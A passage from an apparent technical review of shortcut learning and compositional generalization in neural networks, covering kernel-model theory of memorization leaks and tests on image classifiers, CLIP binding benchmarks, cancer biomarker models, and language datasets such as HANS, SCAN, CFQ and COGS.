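| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 3.56 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.79 | 3.55 |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

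The conjunction's share of 0.15 after one layer agrees with the figure Cheng and Lippl give for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Even this share makes the answer to 3 + 4 about a quarter too small when $p=1$.

Every layer makes all inputs more alike, but not evenly. After ten layers, two pairs with nothing in common have a similarity of 0.87, and sharing a symbol raises that only to 0.90, a fifth of the way to the similarity of identical pairs. As more layers are added, this fraction shrinks to zero. In that limit, training on one pair has no effect on the model's output for any other, so the model is a lookup table, like the one for cows and camels, that outputs zero for any pair it wasn't trained on. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove this limit for ReLU and similar units, although they read one of the inequalities in the proof off a plot.

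The table describes random layers, but a trained network can counteract this effect, and a design that processes the components separately can avoid it. This fits the image sums in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, where networks that processed each image separately did far better than one that mixed the images from its first layer. The simplest of the separate designs just adds up one output per image, so it cannot store a conjunction.

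### A rule that no such sum can express

A kernel model with a conjunction salience of zero would add perfectly, but for some tasks no choice of $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives the right answers when added. Lippl and Stachenfeld's example is transitive equivalence. Six items belong to two hidden classes, for example A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. The model receives two items and has to classify them as equivalent or not. From training pairs in which A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, it should infer that A is equivalent to C.

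Suppose that four pairs are missing from training: (A, C) and (D, F), which are equivalent, and (A, F) and (D, C), which are not. The model should give a positive output for the first two and a negative one for the others. Adding up the outputs for the equivalent pairs gives

$$f_1(A)+f_2(C)+f_1(D)+f_2(F) > 0,$$

while adding up the outputs for the other two gives

$$f_1(A)+f_2(F)+f_1(D)+f_2(C) < 0.$$

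These are the same four numbers, so they can't both be true, and the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. More training pairs might remove some of these conflicts from the test, but the model would have memorized those pairs instead of inferring them. In simulations with randomly generated representations, kernel models learned the training pairs but scored at chance on the new ones.

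An XOR rule causes the same problem, and the model can't do multiplication either. But it can order the items by giving each one a rank and subtracting one rank from the other, which is a sum of the required form. Someone who knew only that both tasks involve transitive reasoning would have no reason to expect a kernel model to succeed at one and fail at the other.

Networks that change their representations can avoid this restriction. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks from very small initial weights, which puts them in the feature-learning regime, and the networks generalized correctly on transitive equivalence. Each hidden unit had identical weights for equivalent items, so a unit that responded to A with B and to B with C also responded to A with C. Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute this to such networks' tendency to fit the data with few distinct features, which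 leads them to reuse a unit for overlapping pairs.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar difference between lazy and rich networks in judging whether two symbols are the same. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations that took a lot of training data to learn, while rich networks reached the best achievable accuracy once trained on enough symbols.

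### Tests on images

To test whether the leak occurs in ordinary image networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the symbols with pictures. In one version, each input contained two handwritten digits from MNIST, either directly on top of each other in separate channels or offset by some number of pixels. In the other, each input was a pair of small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, such as cats and ships. Each category stood for a value, so a cat could stand for −3. They reassigned the values at random for each of ten runs because some categories look more alike than others.

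They trained convolutional networks on 20,000 digit inputs. For the photographs, they trained residual networks and Vision Transformers on 40,000 inputs. Residual networks are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and Vision Transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They trained all the layers, so these networks didn't have to behave like kernel models.

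Predictions for new combinations were compressed. When the researchers plotted the average prediction for each combination against the correct sum, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope below 1, as the formula predicts. The points for residual networks and Vision Transformers were somewhat more scattered.

Changing the distance between the digits varied the salience. A convolutional filter covers a small area, so digits that are close together end up in the same filters. $S(1;2)$, measured in a middle layer, was lower for closer digits, as was the slope on new combinations. Distance had no systematic effect on performance for familiar combinations, so the closer digits weren't simply harder to read. The other two architectures also had higher slopes at larger distances, though the effect was much smaller for the Vision Transformers. The theory assumes an exact fit to the training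 data, which neither of these architectures achieved.

Larger training sets also raised the slope. The convolutional networks trained on seven sets, in which one to four values appeared in every pairing. As predicted, the slope mostly did not depend on whether the new combinations required extrapolation. The exception was at $p=4$, where the slope was lower when the fully paired values were −2, −1, 1 and 2 than when they were −4, −3, 3 and 4, although the formula gives the same $m$ for both.

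As expected, convolutional networks with more fully connected layers at the end also had larger errors on new combinations, though the researchers tested this on only one training set ($p=1$).

They also checked directly whether the networks added up one number per component. A regression that allowed only such sums predicted the average outputs on new combinations very well, and better than it predicted the outputs on training and test combinations together. One would expect that difference if the networks used an extra term for familiar pairs. The good fit on new combinations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the correct answers are also sums, so the regression would also fit a network that had learned addition by a different method.

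### Where the formula stops working

The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. For the convolutional networks with $p=1$, Lippl and Stachenfeld computed the salience of a kernel approximation of each network before and after training. The salience changed substantially, so these networks were not in the lazy regime. Networks with a higher initial salience for single components generally had higher slopes, but the slopes did not follow the formula's curve.

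Networks that learn features can also sometimes avoid the leak entirely. ReLU networks trained on plain symbols still gave compressed answers when only 0 appeared in every pairing. But when −4 and 4 did, they added the new pairs perfectly. With −2 and 2, they were perfect for values within that range and wrong outside it. A kernel model with any salience on the conjunction would fall short in all of these cases. Lippl and Stachenfeld don't explain the difference, but it suggests that the $p=4$ exception in the image experiments was more than noise, and that extrapolation matters for trained networks in a way it doesn't for kernel models.

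The assumption that all components are equally different from each other also matters. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested representations from 1,800 models built to separate an image's factors of variation, such as an object's shape and position. They used horizontal and vertical positions as the two components. Nearby positions probably had similar representations, which violates the assumption. The outputs were still roughly sums of one number per component, but a higher $S(1;2)$ was not associated with a smaller error. Measuring the salience may therefore help little in predicting the leak when components resemble each other.

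The result was clearer for randomly generated representations, whose average slope closely matched the formula, though individual slopes varied widely. A single trained model's slope could likewise differ a good deal from the prediction without contradicting it.

None of these experiments used large language models. Cheng and Lippl later tested a related theory by fine-tuning language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but the task was to learn an order of items with an exception to it, not to add values. Their test therefore doesn't establish whether such a model's numerical answers fall short on new combinations, as the image networks' did.

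### Measuring the shortfall

A leak in an addition task shrinks the predicted sums toward zero, and several common measures would miss this. With $S=0.4$ and $p=1$, the predictions on the 64 new pairs correlate perfectly with the correct sums. The average error is zero, because positive sums come out too low and negative ones too high by the same amounts. The model would also get a perfect score if it were tested only on which of two pairs has the larger sum. The root-mean-square error, about 1.3, does show a problem, but scattered random errors could produce the same figure.

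The slope is more informative. To measure it, a tester can average the predictions over several images of each new combination, plot the averages against the correct answers and fit a line. The same plot for new images of familiar combinations serves as a control. Uncertainty about what an image shows may also pull predictions toward the average answer, but it would do so for both kinds of combination, whereas a leak lowers the slope only for new ones.

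## Testing image models on new combinations

In the addition experiments, every image stood for a number, so a memorization leak showed up as a low slope. Most image models are classifiers, and for those a tester has to count right and wrong answers on a combination split.

### Building the split

The first step is to list the factors that vary between images and the values each can take. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) used rendered objects in eight colours and four shapes, giving 32 combinations. They trained on some combinations and held out the rest. For example, the training images included red spheres and grey cubes but no red cubes.

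Every colour and every shape has to occur in training, preferably with more than one partner, so that the images show which word refers to the colour and which to the shape. The held-out combinations also need to be split into a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. Pearson and colleagues used four combinations for validation. They also set aside new images of the familiar combinations as a baseline for the scores on new combinations.

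A model may get a new combination wrong because it can't recognize one of the parts, so the tester should score the parts separately. If a model gets the colour right on 90% of familiar objects and the shape right on 90%, and the errors are independent, it will get both right on 81% of them. A score of 81% on new combinations would therefore not suggest a problem with combining parts, but a score of 60% would.

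Pearson and colleagues tested single objects first, then pairs. They compared three models that match images to text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns the image and each candidate caption into embeddings and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. ViLT processes the image and words together in one network. Diffusion Classifier uses the image generator Stable Diffusion and picks the caption that best helps it remove noise from the image. Each model chose among all 32 labels.

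| Model | Familiar combinations | New combinations, validation | New combinations, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before fine-tuning | 80.6% | 67.8% | 87.4% |
| CLIP, after | 95.6% | 93.6% | 91.2% |
| ViLT, before fine-tuning | 50.0% | 34.5% | 44.9% |
| ViLT, after | 94.7% | 63.5% | 77.2% |
| Diffusion Classifier, before fine-tuning | 41.0% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Diffusion Classifier, after | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

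After fine-tuning (further training) on the familiar combinations, only ViLT did much worse on new ones. It labelled cyan cones as blue cones and grey cylinders as grey cubes, although the training images included both cyan spheres and cylinders in other colours.

Held-out combinations can also just be harder, and the rows from before fine-tuning help to check this. The models had not yet trained on any part of the split, so differences between the columns must come from the images themselves or from pretraining. ViLT was already 15.5 points worse on the validation combinations than on the familiar ones, so the 31-point gap after fine-tuning overstates the effect of leaving those combinations out. In images with two objects, CLIP's gap shrank from 15.8 points before fine-tuning (85.3% on familiar combinations and 69.5% on the new test combinations) to 10.2 points after it (90.4% and 80.2%),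 although the fine-tuned scores alone would suggest a failure to generalize.

A more direct control is to train a second model on data that includes the held-out combinations. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) makes this comparison for combinations of an object class and a visual domain, such as quick drawings. CLIP could generalize weakly to classes it had not seen in the test domain, but it did worse than a model that had seen them there. Both models are tested on the same images, so image difficulty can't explain the difference.

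Scores also depend on which labels the model can choose from. Fine-tuned ViLT scored 99.3% on the new test combinations when images had two objects and the model chose among three labels, all held out of training. It scored only 77.2% on single objects with all 32 labels available. The short list had no familiar labels that the model could wrongly choose. Fine-tuned CLIP scored 99.4% on the two-object validation set, higher than on familiar combinations, probably because the set's four combinations were so easy to tell apart. Pearson and colleagues also ran a harder version with five options, including familiar labels and labels with the parts swapped. All three models did poorly on its left-and-right questions.

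### Camera traps and pasted birds

Many of the older tests vary the background. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph passing animals. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, so a network can learn which animals usually appear with that background. A classifier trained on pictures from some sites had an error rate of about 19% on new pictures from those sites and 41% on pictures from other sites.

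Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to about 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. Since cropping removes most of the background, something else must contribute to the remaining gap, perhaps the lighting or the camera angle. This is also not strictly a combination split, because a new site is itself an unfamiliar part. A strict split would leave coyotes at one site out of the training set, for example, but include coyotes from other sites and other animals from that site.

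Sagawa and colleagues gave testers more control with the Waterbirds dataset, which they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In the test set, half of each kind appear on the matching background. Because 240 training images have mismatched backgrounds, the dataset tests rare combinations rather than absent ones. Without those images, the training labels would fit a rule based on either the bird or the background, as in the cow and camel example.

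Every image in Waterbirds is a composite, including the aligned ones, so the odd look that pasting can produce doesn't by itself explain why a network does worse on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water. But a dark bird could be harder to see in a forest than on a lake. Training another network on equal numbers of images from all four groups would show how much of the gap is due to this difference in visibility. The gains reported for many of the retraining methods discussed later were measured on Waterbirds, so its peculiarities affect much of the evidence on remedies.

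### Changed answer priors

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) rearranged the VQA data, a set of questions about images, so that types of question were paired with different common answers in training and in the test. They called the result VQA-CP. In its first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. One standard model with access to the images was 25% accurate on the second version, compared with 52% on the ordinary split of the same data.

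A method can score well under this design by avoiding answers that were common in training, without making better use of the image. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80% of some type of yes/no question in training and 20% in the test. Always answering "no" would then score 80% on the test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that published methods relied on knowledge of how VQA-CP was built, and that researchers often used the test set to choose their models. On some types of question, a method that generated answers at random beat the best published results.

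Separate validation combinations, like those of Pearson and colleagues, prevent tuning on the test set, but a method can still exploit a reversal that both sets share. It therefore helps to also report accuracy on an ordinary random split, where always answering "no" would score only 20%.

### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), whose first author is also Geirhos, put two cues from different objects into one image. It starts from a puzzle in earlier work on convolutional networks (CNNs). They could classify images that preserved an object's texture but destroyed its overall shape, yet they were bad at recognizing sketches, which do the opposite. The cue-conflict test gives one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is then

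$$\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}.$$

It was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, also from 2018, researchers filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object. VGG-19, another ImageNet network, ranked the label for the shape first for only five silhouettes, and 209th on average. The network depended more on shape for man-made and rigid objects, and more on texture for animals.

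The shape-bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither the image's shape nor its texture. A network that gave 4 shape answers, 1 texture answer and 95 other answers on 100 images would have a shape bias of 80%. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, report that an untrained network had a high shape-bias score but an accuracy of 5.75%.

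The raw accuracies are more informative. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five of the best networks got the shape right in 35% of trials and the texture in 27% when the images had no shading to suggest depth. People got 87% and 56%. The formula turns these figures into similar shape biases, 56% for the networks and 61% for people, even though people recognized the shape two and a half times as often. The two tests differed because the researchers told people which cue to use but read the networks' probabilities for both. They point out that people's accuracy on shape alone was still higher than the networks' accuracy on shape and texture combined.

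Researchers still disagree about whether these networks are biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as short pieces of an outline. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares both kinds of test and finds that standard CNNs still favour texture over global shape when the two compete. It attributes most evidence for shape bias to local fragments. Neither paper finds that these networks make much use of an object's overall form, and much of the dispute is about whether a piece of outline counts as shape.

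A study of more than 200 networks, published in *iScience* in September 2026, tested recognition of overall shape more directly. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, some images were plain black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but destroyed its usual outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Models trained on images paired with text were more like people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

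In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines with small crosses. People still recognized the objects easily, while most of the networks failed completely and labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness with highly fragmented outlines. They tested 1,038 networks and 50 people on 12 categories, and most of the networks scored barely above chance.

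These images are very different from the networks' training photographs. People's success shows that the outline contains enough information to identify the object, but the networks' failure doesn't prove that they ignore outlines in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. A useful control for the cue-conflict test would use the same image processing to give a cat's outline the texture of another cat. If accuracy also fell on those images, the processing would be partly responsible.

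### Familiar bindings in tests of CLIP

Models such as CLIP also have to match each attribute to the right object, which is called binding. Many benchmarks test this by offering a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "a brown horse on green grass" and "a green horse on brown grass". But brown horses are more common than green ones, so a model could choose correctly without using the image.

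Peng, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, examined whether rising scores on these benchmarks reflect better binding or memorized combinations. They first built a synthetic dataset in which they controlled which bindings occurred in training, with separate test sets where all, some or none of the bindings were familiar. For all nine versions of CLIP's underlying network that they tried, accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the bindings were familiar.

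With real benchmarks they couldn't control the training data in this way. They used COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for the data that teaches CLIP to match images and text. On one part of the ARO benchmark, the correct captions overlapped with COCO's bindings 79.8% of the time and the swapped captions 41.8%. If these percentages refer to whole captions, a model that always preferred the caption with the familiar binding, and guessed when both or neither had one, would score

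$$0.5 + \frac{0.798-0.418}{2} = 0.69,$$

or 69% without looking at the image.

To remove this shortcut, Peng and colleagues kept only the examples in which all the bindings overlapped with COCO or none did, so familiarity no longer indicated which caption was correct. The ranking of the models changed on these examples, so some of the reported differences between methods must depend on the excluded examples. The researchers conclude that the reported improvements probably overstate how much better CLIP has become at binding. But only 1.2% of the examples had no familiar binding, so the benchmark has few examples that test new bindings. The drop from seen to unseen bindings also appeared on two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, but with more noise.

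Gains from fine-tuning are hard to interpret when the training and test images come from the same sources. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), four models fine-tuned on COCO averaged 56–58% across a range of compositional benchmarks, compared with 52% for the original CLIP. Several of these benchmarks take their images from COCO or from Visual Genome, another collection of annotated photographs. The paper notes that the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from adapting to those sources and how much from broader improvement.

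A binding that is absent from COCO may still be familiar to CLIP, whose pretraining data is far larger. *CREPE* (2023) addressed this with separate test sets for three known pretraining collections. Each test set is divided into seen combinations, unseen combinations and combinations with an unseen part. This works when researchers can search the pretraining data. If a developer keeps that data private, testers can't be sure that any ordinary combination is new to the model.

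### Cancer biomarkers within patient groups

In medicine, testers rely on the combinations that occur in patients, so they have to look for patients who have the core feature without the spurious one, or the reverse. A team led by Fayyaz Minhas at the University of Warwick used this approach to test models that predict molecular biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, from microscope images of tumours. Such models could make biomarker testing faster and cheaper if they were reliable. The study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026, covered more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

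Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* (2026) gives the example of mutations in the BRAF gene. These often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which short repeated stretches of DNA pick up errors. A model can learn what tumours with MSI look like and report a BRAF mutation whenever it detects that appearance. Its predictions then become unreliable for patients who have only one of the two.

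Some invented numbers show how a good overall score can conceal this. Suppose that 1,000 tumours divide as follows.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 |
| No MSI | 40 | 810 |

A model that detects only MSI, but does so perfectly, finds 60 of the 100 mutated tumours and correctly reports no mutation in 810 of the 900 others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 75%. Among the tumours with MSI, it always reports a mutation, so it gets all 60 mutated tumours right and all 90 others wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Among the tumours without MSI, it never reports a mutation, which also gives 50%. A model that recognized the effects of the mutation itself could keep its accuracy in both groups.

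The Warwick team made the same kind of comparison within strata, groups of patients who share a possible confounder, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, which the researchers take as evidence that the models depended on the shared feature. A fall alone doesn't mean that a model learned nothing about the biomarker, because a model that uses both the biomarker's own signal and the shared feature would also lose some accuracy. Any remaining accuracy above chance can't come from the feature that defines the stratum, but it could come from another, such as differences in grade among MSI-positive tumours. Small strata also make the estimates less certain.

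The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. On some tasks, the models predicted biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy, compared with around 75% for grade alone. Pathologists assign the grade anyway, so the models were about five percentage points more accurate than information that was already available. The models could also have reached much of their accuracy by estimating the grade from the image. To find out whether a model adds anything to the grade, one would have to predict the biomarker from the grade alone, then from the grade and the model's output together, and compare the results on new patients.

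## Testing language models on new combinations

Researchers can be sure that a combination is new to a language model if they train a small model from scratch on a dataset they control. They can also fine-tune a larger model on such a dataset, but the combination may have appeared in its pretraining data, so the model's failures are easier to interpret than its successes.

### Word overlap in language inference

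Hypothesis-only baselines cannot detect overlap in wording between the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS to find out whether models rely on such overlap. It targets three shortcuts, or "heuristics", each of which leads a model to answer "entailment". The lexical overlap heuristic applies when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The subsequence heuristic applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic applies when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

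| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | BERT's accuracy when entailment is right | BERT's accuracy when entailment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

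HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs. The heuristics give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set but averaged 55% over the six HANS scores, which is close to chance. The scores by class show that it answered "entailment" almost every time rather than guessing.

The training data made this a good strategy. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them by adding a second shortcut based on negation. For the subsequence heuristic, they counted 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 contradicting ones.

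To keep the sentences from being too strange, the researchers chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly go with any verb, and used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. Crowd workers scored 76%, with nearly the same accuracy on both classes (75% and 77%), and three linguists scored 97%. The crowd figure leaves out the 105 of 200 participants who got simple control questions wrong, so it somewhat overstates human accuracy. But the crowd workers' errors were split evenly between the two classes, which is very different from BERT's pattern.

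BERT probably had the grammar it needed. Earlier work had found that it handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subject from object, yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, it scored 100% in all six categories. They then left some sentence types out of the added data to test whether BERT had learned anything general. It got every swapped pair right without training on that type, but scored 0% on passives for which "entailment" was the right answer. The added data still included passives with the opposite answer, so BERT may have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive means no entailment.

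### Sentence patterns tied to a topic

A shortcut can also come from the grammar of a prompt. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as "adverb, verb, name, participle" for "Where is Paris located?" If geography questions usually have one template and food questions another, the template might determine what kind of answer a model gives.

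To test this, they took facts derived from Wikipedia, each linking two names through a relation such as country or genre. They gave each relation its own template but worded all the templates neutrally, roughly as "X has an association with Y", so that the words didn't reveal the relation. They fine-tuned the open language model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples, then put facts into the templates of other relations, so that the model had seen the fact and the template before, but not together.

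| OLMo-2 Instruct | Own template | Another relation's template | Own template, key words replaced by antonyms | Own template, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Substituting antonyms hardly affected the results, although it changed the meaning of the sentence. Substituting random words with the same parts of speech did affect them, so the template alone was not enough to produce the answer.

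The drop has more than one possible explanation. The data contained about two examples per subject, and if some people appeared with both a birthplace and an occupation, for instance, the neutral wording would have left the template as the only sign of which one to give. A model that then gave an occupation when asked for a birthplace, because the template usually went with occupations, would have correctly learned the pattern in the data. A model might also have stored the answer under the combination of name and template, which would be closer to a memorization leak. Sorting the wrong answers by type would help to separate these explanations, since only a model that follows the template should favour the type that usually goes with it.

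Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instructions written with fixed templates. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted, accuracy fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. They call this last result speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2.

Their definition of the two conditions is also a problem. For each input, they counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. Any model that tends to repeat its mistakes when a few words change would therefore do worse on cross-domain templates, whether or not it associates templates with topics. The experiment with controlled training data is better evidence.

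### Commands in SCAN

In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the recurrent networks in the original experiments, which read a sequence one item at a time, were almost perfect when the data was split randomly into training and test sets. They did very poorly when tested on action sequences longer than any in training, or on words they had learned only in isolation.

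In the best-known version of the isolated-word test, training includes "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of command but "jump" only by itself. The test then uses commands such as "jump twice". People find this easy. According to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), someone who hears that "dax" is a verb can use it in all kinds of constructions without knowing what it means.

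But the training data don't label "jump" as a verb. They contain three words that combine with "twice" and one, "jump", that never does, so the network could reasonably learn that "jump" always stands alone. The same paper says that the networks fail because they memorized real biases in the training set. It proposes an architecture that processes syntax and meaning separately, which did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Training on many varied SCAN-like tasks, covered in a later section, can also supply the missing evidence.

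Loula and colleagues (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, point out a different weakness in the long-sequence test. These networks have difficulty with long sequences anyway, so failing the test is weak evidence about their ability to combine familiar parts. The researchers designed new splits in which every word had already appeared in combinations during training. For example, a network that knew "jump", "around" and "right" from other commands had to carry out "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably more than before, but still not systematically enough for the researchers to change their conclusion.

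Success on SCAN can be misleading too. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the dataset doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. Dessì and Baroni later found that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, which suggests they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

### Matched parts in CFQ

If a test set differs from the training set in vocabulary or length as well as in its combinations, it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2019) introduced the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset designed to separate these differences. The task is to translate English questions into database queries. One question asks which art director of a certain film was a parent of a certain person.

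A program generates each question from a set of rules and records which ones it used. Individual rules are called atoms, and combinations of them are called compounds. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), which adapts the method to data that wasn't generated by a program, gives a simpler example: "longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound.

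Suppose the training questions are split equally between the longest river and the shortest road, and the test questions between the longest road and the shortest river. All four atoms are then equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is zero. The two sets share no compounds, so the compound divergence is as high as it can be. A fair test would need more words, so that each one had several partners in training. CFQ's hardest splits maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence small.

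Keysers and colleagues tested three architectures, and all three became less accurate as compound divergence rose. Differences in compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11–22% for differences in input or output length. A split based on output length, however, produced lower accuracy than its compound divergence would predict, perhaps because its atom divergence was also slightly higher.

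According to *-CFQ* (2020), architectures designed for compositional generalization also did worse as compound divergence rose. The form of the answer also affects how hard a test is. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned CFQ into a yes-or-no task and took its wrong queries from the mistakes of trained models. Without those queries, the task would have been too easy and probably wouldn't have required composition. Similarly, Pearson and colleagues' image models scored higher when the list of labels was short.

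### COGS and newer query tests

In COGS, by Kim and Linzen, a model must convert a sentence into a representation of its meaning. The lexical cases put a familiar word in a new grammatical role, such as a noun that occurs only as a subject in training and then appears as an object. The structural cases combine familiar constructions in new ways, such as nesting phrases more deeply than in training. The lexical cases are close to SCAN's "jump" test, because the model has to extend to one word the uses it has learned for similar words. In a structural case, the model may have learned every word's uses and still have to handle a sentence with a new structure.

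*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) reports that models trained on COGS often failed on alternations such as the dative shift, the change from "gave the book to Liam" to "gave Liam the book". The researchers also ran their own tests, in which large language models translated questions into database queries. A model might have examples showing how to ask for the spouse of one person's child, and for someone who is both the spouse of one person and the parent of another. The test question then combines the two patterns.

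The data came in three versions, with examples that contained up to 75%, 50% or 25% of the links in each full question, and always enough to learn the parts. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09. This looks like the CFQ result, but length may explain part of the decline, because the test used the largest of the remaining questions, and these became longer relative to the examples as the examples got smaller. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't fully explain the low scores, because no model scored above 0.57 on the easiest version even when the prompt contained everything needed to build the answer.

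### Multiplication by familiar fragments

A model might get some new combinations right without learning the rule, by recognizing pieces of the calculation that it has seen before. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of 47 × 36 depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, which ends in 2. The next digit depends on two more products and the 4 carried from 42. Since 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, the digit is 9 and another 4 carries over. The remaining digits come from 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, for an answer of 1,692.

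A model that has seen many multiplication problems whose factors end in 7 and 6 can get the last digit right without being able to carry out the other steps. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million of four-digit numbers, so whole problems soon become too numerous to memorize, but pieces such as 7 × 6 recur constantly.

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues studied language models on multiplication and logic puzzles. As Schmidt and colleagues summarize the results, even advanced models failed systematically when a problem needed a more complex chain of steps than those in training. Dziri and colleagues attributed the failures to linearized subgraph matching, in which a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and most current language models) matches parts of the calculation to parts it has seen before. In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), Chang, Park and colleagues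 note that this explanation leaves open when and why such matching occurs, and they set out to define exactly which new inputs it can handle.

### The coverage principle

Suppose that a model answers questions in two steps. It has to identify a relative and then look up a fact about that person. Carol is both Ann's mother and Bob's aunt, but her name never appears in the training data, which contains these three examples:

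- Ann's mother, birthplace: Lyon
- Bob's aunt, birthplace: Lyon
- Ann's mother, employer: the post office

"Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" had the same answer in the one context they shared. If the model treats the two phrases as interchangeable, it can work out that Bob's aunt also works for the post office without having seen that question or needing to know who Carol is.

Two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if they share at least $k$ contexts in the training data and give the same output in all of them. In the example $k$ is 1, which is weak evidence, because two different women could both have been born in Lyon. The coverage of a dataset is every input reachable from a training example through one or more swaps of equivalent fragments. If the training data never included the same question about both Ann's mother and Bob's aunt, and no third person linked them, the question about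 Bob's aunt's employer would be outside the coverage. The principle is that a model that generalizes only by such swaps has no basis for answering such a question.

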